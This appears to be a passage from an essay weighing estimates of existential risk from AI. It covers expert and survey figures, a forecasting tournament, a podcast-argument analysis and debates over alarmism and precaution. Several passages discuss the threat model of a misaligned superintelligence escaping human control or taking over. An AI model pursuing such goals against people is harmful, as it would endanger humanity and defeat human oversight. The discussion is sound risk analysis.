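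These people are estimating different things over different periods, so averaging their answers makes no sense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader. It lists 46% for Christiano, which in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"* was the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Hinton's answers vary too. MIRI quotes him as calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable number, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

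Surveys avoid having to choose which famous people to quote. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of researchers who publish at major AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

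The 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, had 1,580 respondents. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority and that more than half gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. That puts the median at 10% or higher, which looks like a doubling in a year.

Some of that rise could be due to wording. In 2023, another group of respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would lead to extinction or disempowerment. That was twice the median for AI causing the same outcome in any way, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Small changes in a question can therefore change the answer as much as a year of progress does.

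In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics underestimate how robust the surveys are. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, though knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting how it will affect society. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in a more recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

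The estimate depends heavily on who answers. Organizers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked the audience a similar question beforehand, and the median answer was about 50%, probably because worried people are more likely to attend. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the researchers' question. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, including the published surveys. People can also repeat a familiar number, so agreement on 10% is weaker evidence than it looks.

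### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested whether people disagree about the danger of AI only because they haven't listened to one another. It brought together 22 people who disagreed, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group consisted of experts on AI and its risks, and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters of the kind Tetlock identified.

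The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

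The groups were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) notes that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe eventually. The groups disagree partly about speed. Skeptics expect slower change, which gives them a reason to expect that people will have time to adapt.

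In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but were still too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

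Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, not catastrophe, so someone who was badly wrong about revenue and mathematics could still be right that people will keep control of their machines. The scores weaken any low estimate of the risk that depends on AI advancing slowly, including part of the skeptics' case in the 2023 study, but they aren't evidence about whether a very capable AI would turn against people.

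### Which premises divide the two sides

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact points on which the two sides disagree. They used language models to analyze what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI's risks in episodes from 2018 to 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises, stated and unstated, and sorted these by type. The study then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find premises that contradicted each other.

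Koçak and colleagues also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If people disagreed about everything equally, each type of premise would make up the same share of the disagreements as of the arguments. The shares were quite different:

| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can stop a bad one | 28.6% | 40.1% |
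| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Past technologies led to countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are therefore about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree on the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

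The pessimists' most common argument on the podcast was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists most often answered that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Some added, as Pinker does, that AI lacks the drives evolution gave us. Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute as being about whether AI is an artifact whose behaviour its makers can foresee, or a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw.

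Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and what people say in an interview may not be why they believe it. Language models also did most of the sorting, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. But Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 study reached a similar conclusion after people had argued directly for weeks. If they are right, evidence could narrow the disagreement, which it rarely can when people want different things. However, the most important evidence, about how a superintelligence behaves, may come too late to be useful.

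### Whether alarm does harm

Pinker's open letter appeared under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." He had given reasons for this view in *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic. He cited the mythical "missile gap" that fed the nuclear arms race and the weapons Iraq turned out not to have in 2003. He added that people can worry about only so many things, and that those who think humanity is doomed may stop trying to solve its problems.

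His examples fit one kind of fear about AI fairly well. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes how each AI company justifies going faster by pointing to a rival that might be less careful, so that "speed becomes safety". Fear of a rival's superintelligence could make one arrive sooner, just as fear of a missile gap produced more missiles. But people who warn that everyone should slow down want the opposite. Similar alarm about the ozone layer led to a 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying it, and the layer is recovering.

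There is less sign that people have given up. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People apparently hold this belief and carry on with their lives. Answering a poll takes little effort, so the result may show only that people find the danger plausible, not that they feel much fear.

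### Who benefits from the story

Ball calls the threat of extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and that the danger of AI adds to it. He is dismayed that reporters assumed the people who make the technology must know best.

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the case more fully. If AI might end the world, the executives who build it can present themselves as its reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and should be left to make the decisions. Meanwhile, Amazon's software tracks warehouse workers' movements, and people in poor countries look at images of abuse all day to train AI to filter such images. In his version of the Distraction Argument, talk of superintelligence diverts both attention and regulation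 from these people.

Alexander replies that the companies didn't invent the fear. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. When he left OpenAI in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone, risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei was debating how superintelligence might destroy humanity. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

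This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are a marketing trick. It doesn't fully answer O'Sullivan, because a sincere belief can still be useful to the company whose leaders hold it. But a useful belief may also be true, just as a flood may come even though companies that sell flood insurance benefit from the fear of one. Because a chief executive has a commercial interest, their estimate deserves less trust than one from a researcher with nothing to sell, and this applies equally to executives who say there is no danger.

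In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but didn't make them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about individual readers, but it doesn't settle O'Sullivan's complaint about governments, which have limited money and staff and may spend them on one danger at the expense of another.

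### Precaution and tiny probabilities

Even a fairly small chance of extinction might justify strong precautions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that accepting a 10% chance would be inconsistent with how we treat other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence.

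In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why his colleague Jacob Tsimerman gave up pure mathematics to work on AI safety after winning a Fields Medal. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

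This reasoning has no natural stopping point. Suppose the future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten billion would then be worth a million lives, and almost any project said to reduce that risk would take priority over a hospital. O'Sullivan objects that hypothetical future lives come to outweigh the suffering of people living today. Philosophers call an extreme version "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger with no evidence gets your wallet by promising a large enough reward. Nobody can estimate an effect as small as one in ten billion, or even tell whether a given project would raise or lower the risk.

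But most estimates in this dispute aren't that small, and the argument for precaution doesn't need to count future people. Even the skeptics' 0.12% would mean about ten million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone now alive. That is enough to justify inexpensive measures such as independent testing, provided they work.

The case for measures with serious downsides depends much more on the estimated chance of extinction. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI delayed medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year. Ten million people would die as a result. On that basis alone, the pause would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% could easily believe that it would. For a skeptic who puts it at 0.12%, the pause would have to remove the entire risk just to save as many lives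 as it lost. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including the risk that the powers needed to enforce a halt would help authoritarian governments.
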